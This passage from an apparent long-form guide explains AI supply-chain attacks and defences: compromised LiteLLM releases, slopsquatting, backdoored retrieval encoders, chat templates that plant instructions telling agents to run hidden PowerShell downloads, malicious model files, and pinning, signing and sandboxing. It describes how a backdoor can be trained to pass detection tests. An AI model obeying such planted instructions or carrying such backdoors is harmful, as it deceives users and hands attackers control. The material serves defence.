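LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0. After March, it had told users how to check the signatures on its Docker images. Anyone who did so in October would probably have seen the malicious image pass, because the signature correctly confirmed that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced it.

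The build records for the Docker image listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source, with the extra hyphen. A person could easily overlook this, but a program that compared the name with the expected one would have rejected the image. The official source code for version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, as it had been in March, so checking it would not have helped.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and moved in November to keyless signing, which leaves no stored key to steal. Keyless signing alone wouldn't stop someone who controls the pipeline from getting a malicious release signed.

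### Fake packages and names that a language model made up

An attacker with no access to a popular project can publish a new package under a name that developers expect to find. For example, the fake package langchain-core-mcp combines the name of a genuine package, langchain-core, with the abbreviation for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. LangChain keeps many of its integrations in separate packages, so a developer could easily mistake this for an official one.

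Coding assistants have given attackers another source of package names to register. Language models sometimes write code that imports a package that doesn't exist, usually one with a plausible name. If an attacker registers that name, developers who follow the model's suggestion will install the attacker's code. This attack is often called slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then looked up the recommended packages in the registries. On average, the share of recommended packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

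An attacker can't register every package name a model might invent, so it matters whether models repeat the same ones. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker could therefore find names worth registering by asking a model common programming questions and recording the packages it invents.

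These rates come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Current assistants may well do better, particularly if they look up a package before recommending it, but a lookup stops helping once an attacker registers the name. When an agent installs packages on its own, the developer also loses a chance to question an unfamiliar name.

In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that language models often generated instructions to install a package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. Hugging Face did have a command of that name, but it came with a package called huggingface_hub. As a test, Lanyado registered huggingface-cli as an empty, harmless package, which had received more than 30,000 downloads in three months when he published his findings in March 2024. A research team at Alibaba also included it in published installation instructions. Automated systems probably account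 for some of the downloads, but the Alibaba instructions show that an invented name can spread beyond the people who asked the model.

### Official releases of LangChain and LlamaIndex

No official release of LangChain or LlamaIndex appears to have been found malicious so far. Their known security problems come from coding mistakes, and langchain-core-mcp used LangChain's name but was not an official release.

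This is fairly good evidence against a crude attack like the ones on LiteLLM, because many researchers and automated tools watch popular packages. Machluf reported the October release 27 minutes after it appeared on PyPI. It is weaker evidence against a careful attack. McMahon noticed the March malware because it froze his computer, and a better-written version that looked for one company's keys might have stayed on PyPI much longer.

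The two projects face the same dangers as LiteLLM, including the theft of a publishing token. An attacker can also reach either framework's users through a compromised dependency, without altering the framework itself. LiteLLM warned in its March notice that agent frameworks and orchestration tools could have installed the malicious versions as a transitive dependency, so a developer might have received them while installing a genuine package.

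## How the harm reaches the application's users

Components such as LiteLLM and the encoder can harm the shop's customers, even though customers never install them and most couldn't name them. The assistant may give a wrong answer chosen by an attacker, or follow an instruction hidden in a retrieved document. A thief may also use keys stolen from the shop to reach customers' data. If people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the download may infect those machines too.

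Several things have to go wrong before any of this happens, and the chain often breaks if just one of them doesn't.

### A wrong answer that an attacker chose

Suppose the shop's corpus still contains an old page that gives customers 14 days to return goods instead of 30. An attacker has published an encoder that retrieves this page whenever a question names a certain brand of headphones. A customer loses her refund only if all of these conditions hold:

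1. The developer installs the attacker's encoder.
2. The old page is still in the corpus when the customer asks.
3. The question names the brand.
4. The encoder ranks the old page among the top results.
5. The generator relies on the old page and not on the current one.
6. The customer believes the answer and keeps the headphones.

Published attacks have made retrieval almost certain once the encoder is in place and the question contains the trigger, so the attack is more likely to fail at another step. The developer may choose a well-known encoder instead, or a colleague may delete the old page. If the current page also reaches the generator, the answer may mention both deadlines. A careful customer may also check the terms of sale herself.

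#### A hypothetical day at the shop

The numbers in this example are invented. The assistant receives 5,000 questions a day, and the backdoored encoder is already installed.

| Step | Share that continues | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | | 5,000 |
| The question contains the trigger | 2% | 100 |
| The encoder retrieves the attacker's page | 99% | 99 |
| The generator follows the page | 50% | 49.5 |

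The assistant gives about 50 corrupted answers a day, or roughly 1,500 a month. If all of them would otherwise have been right, overall accuracy falls by 49.5/5,000, or just under one percentage point. If the assistant normally gets 90% of its answers right, accuracy falls by about 0.9 points, because some of the corrupted answers would have been wrong anyway.

The developer probably wouldn't notice. If she grades 200 random answers a week, she can expect about 20 ordinary mistakes and two corrupted answers. With a sample of that size, chance often moves the measured accuracy by two points. But among the 100 daily questions that name the brand, accuracy drops from 90% to about 45%. She would see this quickly if she sorted the graded answers by product and had enough for each.

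The least certain number is the rate at which the generator follows the page. At the highest rates Clop and Teglia measured, the shop's assistant would give about 90 corrupted answers a day with Llama-3 and 27 with Vicuna.

#### No confirmed case

None of the incidents and studies described so far includes a confirmed case of a backdoored encoder harming real users. In the studies, researchers built the encoder, chose the trigger and supplied the questions. Li and colleagues call retriever backdoors a practical threat. Their results support this for the later steps of the attack, since the backdoored retriever fetched vulnerable code and the generator copied it. But Li and colleagues assume that a developer adopts the attacker's retriever and that the attacker's snippets get into the code collection. Both assumptions are plausible, but the study did not measure how often either holds.

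The lack of a confirmed case is also only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Stolen keys can leave traces, such as strange logins or a large bill, but a wrong return deadline looks to the customer like an ordinary mistake, and the assistant in the example makes about 500 of those a day. Even if the customer complains, the developer will probably suspect the generator or the old page before the encoder.

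### An instruction from a retrieved document

A retrieved page can also contain instructions for the generator. A customer review, for instance, might hide a request to send everyone who asks about refunds to a fake support site. For this to work, the attacker has to get the text into the corpus, the retriever has to rank it near the top, and the generator has to follow it. A backdoored encoder would give it that high ranking.

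The damage depends on what the application lets the model do. The shop's assistant only writes text, so the instruction can deceive a customer but can't change her order. If the developer had given the assistant a tool for issuing refunds or changing delivery addresses, a generator that followed the instruction could use it on the attacker's behalf. Requiring a person to approve each refund would stop a fraudulent one even if every earlier step of the attack had succeeded.

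The nearest real case involves three language models from a Hugging Face account called timdedid, among the five repositories Malspark found in November 2026. The instruction was in the chat template, not in a retrieved document. According to KIberblick, the template looks for "What is" in the user's latest message, then adds a false system instruction telling any agent with access to PowerShell, a Windows command tool, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Customers often type "What is", so a shop that used one of these models as its generator would set off the trigger frequently. The instruction would have no effect if the model had no tool for running commands.

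The attack also works only if the model follows the hidden instructions. Düzgün cites a laboratory study in which Fogel and colleagues tested hidden template instructions on 18 models and four programs for running them, and also hijacked an agent's tools. Their results make the timdedid attack technically credible. But Malspark couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown, and neither Düzgün nor KIberblick identifies a victim. The case shows that someone outside a laboratory has published models with hidden instructions for agents, but it provides little evidence of how often such instructions arrive through a retriever.

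### Exposure of customers' data

The evidence is much stronger for credential theft, because investigators have recovered many keys stolen through the malicious LiteLLM releases. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes that the releases may also have exposed hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The pipeline figure is probably too high, since it seems to count stolen files instead of pipelines.

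A stolen key harms the application's users only if it gives access to something that affects them. The malicious code must run on a machine that holds such a key and be able to send the key out. The thief must then use the key before its owner cancels it, and the service that the key unlocks must accept a connection from the thief's computer.

The harm to customers depends on which key is stolen. With the shop's key for the model provider, a thief can run up a bill but may not be able to read old conversations. A database password could expose names, addresses and orders. A key with write access to the vector store would let a thief add false passages to the index, so customers could get wrong answers even without a backdoor in the encoder.

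Much less is known about how often the LiteLLM thefts harmed applications' users than about the thefts themselves. The thieves Wiz saw testing keys in October seemed to want free use of AI models, which would hurt the shop more than its customers.

#### When the server leaks conversations directly

An attacker may not need a key. If the shop ran its own generator, it might use Ollama, a popular program for running language models, whose makers also host a site for sharing them. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 0.17.1 that lets an outsider read the program's memory, which can contain access keys, the system prompt and the conversations of other people using the server at the time.

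The attacker sends the server a GGUF file whose header gives a false size for one table of weights. While converting the file, Ollama reads past the end of the data and copies whatever is stored next to it into the new model. The attacker then has the server upload that model to a registry the attacker controls.

The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, has a severity score of 9.1 and probably affects more than 300,000 servers. It is an accidental bug in Ollama's code, so the shop can be vulnerable without having downloaded anything malicious. Customers are exposed only if the server runs an old version and the attacker can reach it over the network. Ollama's interface doesn't require a password by default, so a firewall or a separate login service has to block unauthorized access. The Hacker News presents the attack as hypothetical, so the server count doesn't show how many servers have leaked data.

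### Infection of the user's own machine

Malware in a model file endangers people who download the model and run it themselves, such as the shop's developer or an employee who wants to summarise complaints without sending them to an outside provider. Customers who only talk to the shop's assistant through a website aren't exposed, but customers who installed a desktop version with the model included would be.

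In the privacy-filter case of May 2026, the victim had to run the attackers' script on Windows. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes several later steps at which the infection could still have failed. A later script requested administrator rights through the standard Windows permission prompt, so a user who refused might have stopped it. The script also set Microsoft Defender, the built-in antivirus program, to ignore certain files. The final program checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that cautious people use for testing. A developer who tried the model in one might therefore have escaped infection, seen nothing wrong, and moved the model to her real computer.

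The two Mir2k models required more action from the user, who had to run the command that the model printed. KIberblick explains that loading the file was harmless, because programs such as llama.cpp don't read the part that contained the trojan. Users who ignored the command or didn't run Windows were safe.

Those who ran it were in serious trouble. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. A scheduled task restarted it every ten minutes. It also marked itself as critical to the system, so that ending it would crash Windows. (It could not read passwords protected by a newer kind of encryption in Chrome.)

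Attackers have put working malware of this kind in front of the public, though some earlier finds may not have been real attacks. The researcher who discovered two malicious models in early 2025 told Help Net Security that they looked more like a proof of concept, because they didn't imitate any popular model. In their 2026 study, Ali and Case describe four of the malicious models they discovered as real-world malware. The privacy-filter copy was much more clearly a real attack, because its publishers imitated OpenAI and used a program designed to steal cryptocurrency wallets. There is no reliable count of infected people, since the available figures are for downloads.

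### Fine-tuned and quantised descendants

All four outcomes can also affect people who have never visited the original repository. Developers often publish their own versions of a model. They may fine-tune it on new data or quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed these family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. Quantised copies reach many users but seem less likely than fine-tuned versions to have descendants.

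Whether a descendant is dangerous depends on what the attacker changed:

| What the attacker changed | What a fine-tuned or quantised version probably inherits |
|---|---|
| Weights | The backdoor |
| Code in a pickle file | Usually nothing, because the software writes a new file from the weights in memory |
| Custom Python files | The files themselves, or a setting that still points to the original repository |
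| Chat template | The template, often word for word |

The evidence that models inherit backdoors is strongest for fine-tuning, which did not remove the backdoor in Xu and colleagues' tests. That backdoors survive quantisation is an inference. Rounding changes each weight only slightly, so a strong backdoor would probably survive, though a delicate one might not. *modelDNA* (2026) counts at least ten papers that found signs of a model's ancestry in its weights even after fine-tuning, merging with other models, or quantisation. A descendant evidently keeps much of what was in its parent's weights, but signs of ancestry could survive even if a backdoor did not.

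Malicious pickle code usually spreads no further than the person who makes a new version of the model. But it runs on that person's computer, where it may steal the token used to publish the new version.

#### One flagged model and its relatives

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged as unsafe. Of these, 136 had a total of 419 declared fine-tuned descendants, which together had been downloaded 22,963 times. The database had also flagged 43 of the descendants.

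One text classifier, lxyuan/distilbert-student, had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned versions. Only four of those versions had switched to safetensors, and the rest kept the older file format. The model's name appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 applications hosted on Hugging Face. One repository belonged to the automation tool Activepieces, which names the model in its Hugging Face plugin and publishes container images built from that code.

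These figures show only how far a malicious model could spread. Models are often flagged just because their file format could carry harmful code. The flagged model that appeared most often in code was a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for testing. Fewer than 1% of the flagged models had any declared descendants, so most would have spread very little this way even if they had been malicious.

The true number of descendants is probably higher, because publishers don't have to name a model's parent, and Hugging Face doesn't verify the parents they do name. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that a parent is named for fewer than 30% of models. Some of the rest have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but others have one that their publishers left out.

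Warnings also get lost as developers build new models from existing ones. Laufer and colleagues found that a descendant's model card is, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of descendants' cards contain wording that suggests software wrote them. A developer who uses a version three generations later may never see a warning that Hugging Face puts on the original repository.

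### Copies that remain after the hub removes a model

When Hugging Face disables a repository, code that refers to it only by name can no longer download the files. This protects new users, and the failed downloads may alert existing ones. Copies that were already downloaded are unaffected.

The shop could easily have several copies of its encoder. The library keeps one in a cache on the server. If the developer builds a container image with the encoder inside, every server started from that image gets another copy and doesn't have to contact the hub. There may also be copies in the company's internal model registry and on the laptop of a colleague who left the project. A backdoored encoder would keep retrieving the wrong passages until the developer replaced it and rebuilt the index.

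Other sites may also have copies. On 29 November 2026, after Hugging Face had disabled the originals, KIberblick found a copy of one of the timdedid models on Ollama's site. The copy, timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber, had 173 downloads. KIberblick didn't download it, but the model file's hash in Ollama's published file list matched the one in Malspark's analysis. This is very strong evidence that the two files were identical, but it doesn't show whether anybody had run the copy.

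A mirror can also differ from the original in ways that checking the weights would miss. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves the weights alone, changes the surrounding code and settings, and uploads the bundle again. People who download it may mistake it for the official release because the weights match.

KIberblick advises anyone who may have downloaded one of the five models to search servers, caches and internal registries for the published hashes, because a colleague may have renamed the file. This search finds exact copies but misses a version if someone has fine-tuned it, quantised it again or edited its template, because even a small change gives the file a new hash.

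## Checking a component before it is installed

Hashes can also keep a changed file off the shop's server. If the developer records the hash of every file she has tested, the server can reject any file whose hash doesn't match. This is the easiest of the common checks because she needs no help from the publisher. The others require publishers to sign their files, build services to record what they did, or someone to list what went into a product.

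| Check | Question it answers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning to a hash or commit | Is this the same file as before? | The file was already malicious when she tested it |
| Signature | Who published it? | The publisher is an attacker, or a thief controls the publisher's account |
| Provenance attestation | Where did someone build it, and from what source? | The attacker controls the build pipeline |
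| Bill of materials | What does the product contain? | One of the listed parts is malicious |

A backdoored encoder can pass all four checks. Its publisher can sign it truthfully and list every part, and the file will stay the same for as long as the shop uses it. The developer still needs file scanners and backdoor tests to find out whether the contents are harmless, and both produce errors.

### Pinning a package

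Pinning LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 doesn't by itself determine which file the developer gets. A release on PyPI often consists of several files, for example one for each version of Python. Publishers upload these files one at a time, so PyPI can't detect when a release is complete, as a participant explains in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion among Python developers. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token could add a new file to a release that was years old, though they couldn't replace an existing one.

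If the shop had moved to a newer version of Python, for which 1.82.6 had no file, an attacker could have supplied one. The installer would have chosen that file because it suited the machine, and the version number would still have been correct. A recorded hash prevents this because the new file's hash isn't on the developer's list, so the installation fails.

She also has to pin the transitive dependencies. A lockfile, a generated list of the exact version of every package in a project, saves her from doing this by hand.

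*Pinning Is Futile* (2025) argues that developers need more than pins in their own projects. It also points out that some projects never update their pins, some update them at every new release, and others update them on a schedule, such as every 30 days. A developer who updates her pins as soon as a release appears gets malicious versions almost as quickly as one who has no pins.

### Pinning an encoder and its code

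For a model, the developer sets the `revision` option, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit id, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. A commit id always refers to the same files, whereas a branch moves with every upload and a repository's owner can usually move a tag. The shop's all-MiniLM-L6-v2 needs no custom code, so one commit id covers everything the assistant loads from the hub.

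One commit id isn't enough for every encoder. Suppose the developer switches to nomic-embed-text-v1.5, a newer encoder from the company Nomic AI. The example code on the model card, Nomic AI's *nomic-embed-text-v1.5*, sets trust_remote_code to true and gives no revision. The encoder's Python files have come from a second repository, nomic-bert-2048. If she pins only the encoder, the library can still take the newest code from there, because a separate option, code_revision, defaults to the main branch. She has to set both:

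```python
AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "nomic-ai/nomic-embed-text-v1.5",
    trust_remote_code=True,
    revision="<commit id in the encoder's repository>",
    code_revision="<commit id in nomic-bert-2048>",
)
```

An honest mistake has already caused failures for users without the second pin. In the hub thread *JXM Update ba22e9d Generates Error*, jfroggatt-tech2r reported that a change to nomic-bert-2048 an hour earlier had stopped the model from loading. The change had renamed a class in the configuration code. The thread also includes a complaint that the library had automatically downloaded the new file and broken a running application. The person who made the change reversed it, but an attacker with the same access could have delivered malicious code just as quickly, and would have taken care not to cause an error.

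A log posted on Hugging Face shows the library warning about a new version of a file from nomic-bert-2048 and advising the user to check for malicious code and pin a revision. The library had already downloaded the file by then, and such a warning may go unread if a server restarts at night.

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang et al., 2025) examined 401 GitHub projects that use models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub and found that only 47 (12%) specified a model version. The share that specified a fixed commit is probably lower, because the count includes tags. Most of the models in the sample date from 2019 to 2022, so newer projects may specify versions more often. In 236 of the projects, the models' names appeared only in the source code, so anyone who wanted to pin the models to a version would first have had to search the code for them.

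*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found that developers often confuse trust_remote_code with version pinning and believe that setting one covers both. A developer who makes this mistake may allow a repository's code to run and assume she has also pinned its version.

### Waiting before an update

A pinned package still needs updates, but a developer who waits a few days before accepting a new release gives others time to discover whether it is malicious. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) credits William Woodruff with making the case for this waiting period, or cooldown, in November 2025. Eight of the ten supply-chain attacks he examined had lasted less than a week.

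Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, now waits by default at least three days after a release before proposing it. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives the example of a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The attacker tricked their maintainer into giving up his login details and published versions that redirected cryptocurrency payments. These versions were available for about two hours before npm removed them, long enough for an automated tool to propose them to thousands of projects.

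A three-day wait would have worked well for the best-known package attacks, but much less well for malicious models:

| Malicious component | Time before discovery or removal | Would three days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes or about 3 hours, depending on the source | Yes |
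| Nx, a set of development tools, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | Yes |
| Fake Qwen2 model found by Ali and Case, 2026 | 3 days | Barely, if at all |
| The anthfu model repositories, spring 2026 | About two weeks | No |
| Two models found by ReversingLabs, early 2025 | More than 8 months | No |

The times for Nx come from *Dependency cooldowns*. The timing of the privacy-filter copy is less clear, because it reached the top of the trending list in less than 18 hours, but HiddenLayer traced related repositories back two weeks.

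The difference between packages and models is plausible, since many companies watch popular packages, while a new model repository may attract little attention. The package figures also make waiting look somewhat more effective than it is, because a list of known attacks leaves out undiscovered ones, which last longest. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a dormant backdoor, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. Waiting can still help against a compromised build system if someone notices the problem quickly. LiteLLM's October release came from one, and a two-hour wait would have avoided it.

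A waiting period also needs pinned versions to work. Dependabot delays its own update proposals, but it can't stop a build server from installing the newest version of everything each time it runs, as LiteLLM's pipeline did with Trivy in March.

If every developer waited to install new releases, malicious ones might take longer to discover. McMahon found the March attack on LiteLLM only because he had installed the compromised release. But researchers and automated scanners can inspect a release without using it in a product, and they reported the October release within half an hour. Waiting probably delays discovery most for malware that looks harmless until it runs on a victim's machine.

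#### The cost in security fixes

The main drawback of waiting to install new releases is that it also delays fixes. Attackers began exploiting one Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure. If a company had received the fix at disclosure but waited three days to install it, its server would have been exposed for 52 hours after the attacks began. With a seven-day wait, it would have been exposed for more than six days.

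Dependabot therefore doesn't delay security updates. The exception works only if someone has identified the release as a security fix. If Ponte is right that LlamaIndex removed a dangerous function and described the change as clean-up, an automatic tool would have delayed that release like any other. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* adds that a waiting period doesn't protect against accidental flaws, which can go unnoticed for years. LangChain's "lc" flaw would have gone undetected through any reasonable waiting period.

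A sensible rule for the shop would be to wait three to seven days before installing ordinary updates and to install announced security fixes without delay. It could apply the same rule to the encoder, where a longer wait would do little harm because a model that only computes vectors rarely needs an urgent update.

### Signatures on models

Pinning protects the encoder only after the developer has tested it. To check that the first download came from the right publisher, she can verify its signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes, and signs the list with a private key. The signature covers the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights, so an attacker who added one line to the configuration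 to load malicious code would invalidate it.

The publisher can sign a model with a company certificate, an ordinary key or Sigstore, a free system that creates a key during signing and ties the signature to an existing online account. To check a Sigstore signature, the developer gives the verification software the model, the signature file, the identity she expects and the service that confirms that identity.

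A developer who checks a model's signature has to know in advance who should have signed it. The people behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have signed their copy as Open-OSS, and the signature would have been valid. The check would have exposed the fraud only if the developer had set her software to expect OpenAI's signature.

NVIDIA reports that it signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has tested a system with Google's Kaggle in which the hub signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Authors don't have to change how they work, which should help adoption. But an attacker who uploads a model through a stolen account would presumably get it signed too.

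There seems to be no recent count of how many models on Hugging Face are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared the hub with PyPI, Maven (the main Java registry) and DockerHub. It found that requiring signatures increases their number and that providing dedicated tools improves their quality. Maintainers who start signing usually continue.

Signing is rare where it is voluntary and takes extra effort. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 399,520 code changes uploaded by people. It excluded changes made by bots and those made on GitHub's website, which GitHub signs automatically. Only 9.65% had a correct signature. In machine-learning projects, 82 of 1,723 contributors had signed anything correctly. Signing a code change is a different task from signing a finished model, so these figures are only a rough guide to how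 often model publishers sign their work.

### Provenance, and repeating the build

A provenance attestation records the source code and build pipeline as well as the publisher's name. Comparing the source and pipeline with the expected values would have exposed LiteLLM's malicious Docker image in October, but not the releases that the May 2026 worm sent through genuine pipelines.

A third party can also check a published file by repeating the build and comparing the results. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has made more than 96% of its packages reproducible, meaning that two builds under different conditions give identical files. Liu and Tsai (2026) report this figure in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* and ask whether quantised language models can be made reproducible too.

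The shop would need such a check if it ran its own generator. A company may sign the original weights of a language model, but the smaller GGUF file that people use is often made by a volunteer, and the company's signature doesn't cover it. The volunteer can sign the new file, but could just as easily sign a version with a backdoor. To confirm that the smaller file was made faithfully from the original, somebody has to repeat the quantisation and get a file with the same hash.

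Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. By their rules, none of the 198 recorded enough about the build for an outsider to repeat it, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. For 148, the original weights seemed to be available, along with the calibration data that the quantising software uses to decide which weights matter most. Someone willing to guess the missing settings could have reproduced at least three of the files.

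#### Why honest builds differ

These settings matter because computers round numbers. To calculate a × b + c, some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only at the end. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.5 − 1.9. The product is 1.95. Rounding it to 2.0 before subtracting gives 0.1, while rounding only at the end gives 0.05. Real computers keep many more digits, but a tiny difference can still make the quantising software use a different scale for a block of weights and store different numbers.

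In Liu and Tsai's tests, default builds on two types of processor produced different files for three of four quantisation formats. Changing one compiler setting made the files match for all four. The setting raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, within the margin of error.

The researchers then tried to reproduce eight published files from four Qwen models, whose publisher discloses more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, they matched one file. Once they supplied the rounding setting and the exact precision of each table of weights, they matched seven of the eight on an ordinary x86 processor. The eighth came from an older version of the software, and they never found the right environment for it.

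If untampered builds can differ, an attacker may be able to hide changes among the differences. Liu and Tsai could not reliably detect random changes affecting up to about 0.2% of the weights, and their statistical test did not detect a carefully aimed change to the table that represents words. An exact match would rule out both kinds of tampering during quantisation, but it would not reveal a backdoor in the original weights, because an untampered build would copy that too.

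### Bills of materials

When LiteLLM announced the March attack, a company with a complete bill of materials could have searched it for the malicious versions, including any installed as dependencies of other packages. A bill of materials is therefore most useful after an attack becomes known, although a buyer can also use it to check for vulnerable components before installing a product.

CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for bills of materials, now have fields for AI models, including their licences and training data. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of this information Hugging Face can supply. They ran a free generator from the security organisation OWASP on 97,940 of the hub's models with more than 100 downloads each. Because the tool generated the lists, the results don't show how many publishers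 provide their own.

The generator gives each list a score out of 100:

score = P × Σ (fields present / all fields in the category) × points for the category

P reduces the score when important fields are missing. The average was 54.31. The last column here multiplies the average coverage that Erfan and colleagues report by the points available:

| Category | Points available | Average coverage | Average points |
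|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Name, version, licence and description | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Links to code, papers and other sources | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

These add up to about 57, and the generator's 5% penalty for missing fields brings the total close to the reported average. The score makes the lists look more informative than they are. The 20 points for required fields come from details the generator can fill in for any model, such as the format's name and a serial number. Almost every list also had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were meaningful.

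The more useful fields were often empty. Datasets appeared in 39% of the lists, a link to a code repository in 59%, and a safety assessment in 10%. If a list named no datasets, a developer who learned that a dataset was poisoned couldn't use the list to check whether her encoder had been trained on it.

The generator may have caused some of the gaps. It found no information about intended use in any of the 97,940 models, although model cards commonly have a section on it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect the results. They also found that models with a linked paper were more likely to name their datasets (65%, versus 35% of the others), so the publisher's habits evidently matter too.

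### What hubs and registries enforce

Most of these checks are voluntary, but some hubs and registries apply rules to everyone who uploads. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* compared five model hubs in 2025 and found that only Hugging Face had active, documented security measures. Hugging Face runs file scanners and also checks uploads for accidentally published secrets. TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub relied on restricted file formats instead of systematic scans. Kaggle relied on its community and on isolated environments for running code. PyTorch Hub had no protection of its own and ran whatever Python code a repository contained.

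PyPI has started to reject some badly formed package files. Two programs can read such a file differently, so a scanner might find only harmless code while the installer unpacks something else from the same archive. The stricter checks make this trick harder, but a well-formed package can still contain malware.

Since a change merged on 8 July 2026, PyPI has also rejected new files for any release more than 14 days old, which prevents attackers from adding files to old releases. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says the idea dates from January 2024 but stalled because some projects added support for new Python versions to old releases. The attacks on LiteLLM and another package, Telnyx, revived the discussion in March 2026. PyPI then checked its 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

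Several maintainers complained in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* that the rule broke their automated tests on TestPyPI, a practice copy of the registry where they upload to the same release repeatedly.

PyPI knows of no attack that used the old gap. The new rule wouldn't have stopped either attack on LiteLLM, because both used new version numbers, and an attacker can still add a file during a release's first 14 days. PyPI advises users not to rely on the rule yet, since it hasn't formally defined when a release is closed and offers no way to check. If the shop's developer waits a week before pinning LiteLLM, she should record the hashes as well as the version number, because the release may still accept new files for another seven days.

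## Limiting what an unchecked component can do

The shop's developer could pin every file, scan every model and wait a week before each update, and still install something malicious, because an attacker can prepare a component for the tests it will face. Xu and colleagues did this with their own backdoored encoder, training in a decoy backdoor for 80 steps and then training it away for another 80. The test that adds harmless words to a question and checks the results scored 44.63 from chance before this treatment, out of a possible 50, and 14.66 afterwards. The original backdoor survived, and F1 on triggered questions changed by at most 0.9 points.

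The developer therefore also needs to limit the damage from a component that passes every check. She can contain malicious code by restricting what it can access. She has to control what the application does with the encoder's results to limit the damage from malicious weights.

### Separating the encoder from the keys

In the shop's original set-up, one Python program loads the encoder, searches the index and holds the access keys, so code that runs while the encoder loads can read all of them. The developer can instead run the encoder as a separate program that receives text, returns vectors and has no credentials.

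The encoder needs its own user account or, better, its own container. Running it as a separate process is not enough, because a new process normally inherits the environment variables of the program that started it, including any keys. On Linux, it can usually also read the environment variables of other programs running under the same user account. Many cloud machines also issue temporary credentials to any program that requests them from a fixed internal address, so the encoder should not be able to reach that address either.

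The encoder needs no outgoing connections once its files are on the server. A separate job can download the pinned files and put them in a folder that the encoder can read but not change. She should enforce the network block outside the container, because malicious code can ignore an offline setting in Hugging Face's library. The block should also cover Hugging Face, because the malware that the ARTEX agent published in November 2026 sent stolen data to a repository there.

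Jeremy Powell, security chief at Sumo Logic, told Infosecurity Magazine that "unglamorous" defences matter most now. He named limits on outgoing traffic, network segmentation, and careful handling of credentials.

Credentials should expire quickly and allow only what each service needs. Wiz saw thieves testing keys from the October attack on LiteLLM about four and a half hours after stealing them. A one-hour key would have expired by then. Short lifetimes don't help if malware stays on the machine and steals each new key, but limited permissions still restrict what the thief can do.

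The developer can also switch off features she doesn't use. Her encoder needs neither pickle files nor custom code, so she can accept only safetensors weights and leave trust_remote_code off. Removing optional packages also helps, because some flaws depend on them. The transformers flaw fixed in March 2026 was exploitable only on machines with the kernels package. But such a switch can fail, as the diffusers flaws showed, so she still needs the container.

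### The shop assistant with boundaries

With these limits in place, the assistant consists of five parts:

| Part | Outgoing connections | Credentials | What malicious code there could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download job | Hugging Face and PyPI | None | Alter the files it downloads |
| Encoder | None | None | Read questions and passages, and return false vectors |
| Indexing job | Encoder and vector store | Key to write to the index | Read the corpus and corrupt the index |
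| Assistant, with LangChain | Encoder, vector store, LiteLLM and conversation database | Read-only index key, database password, one-hour LiteLLM key | Read conversations and change answers |
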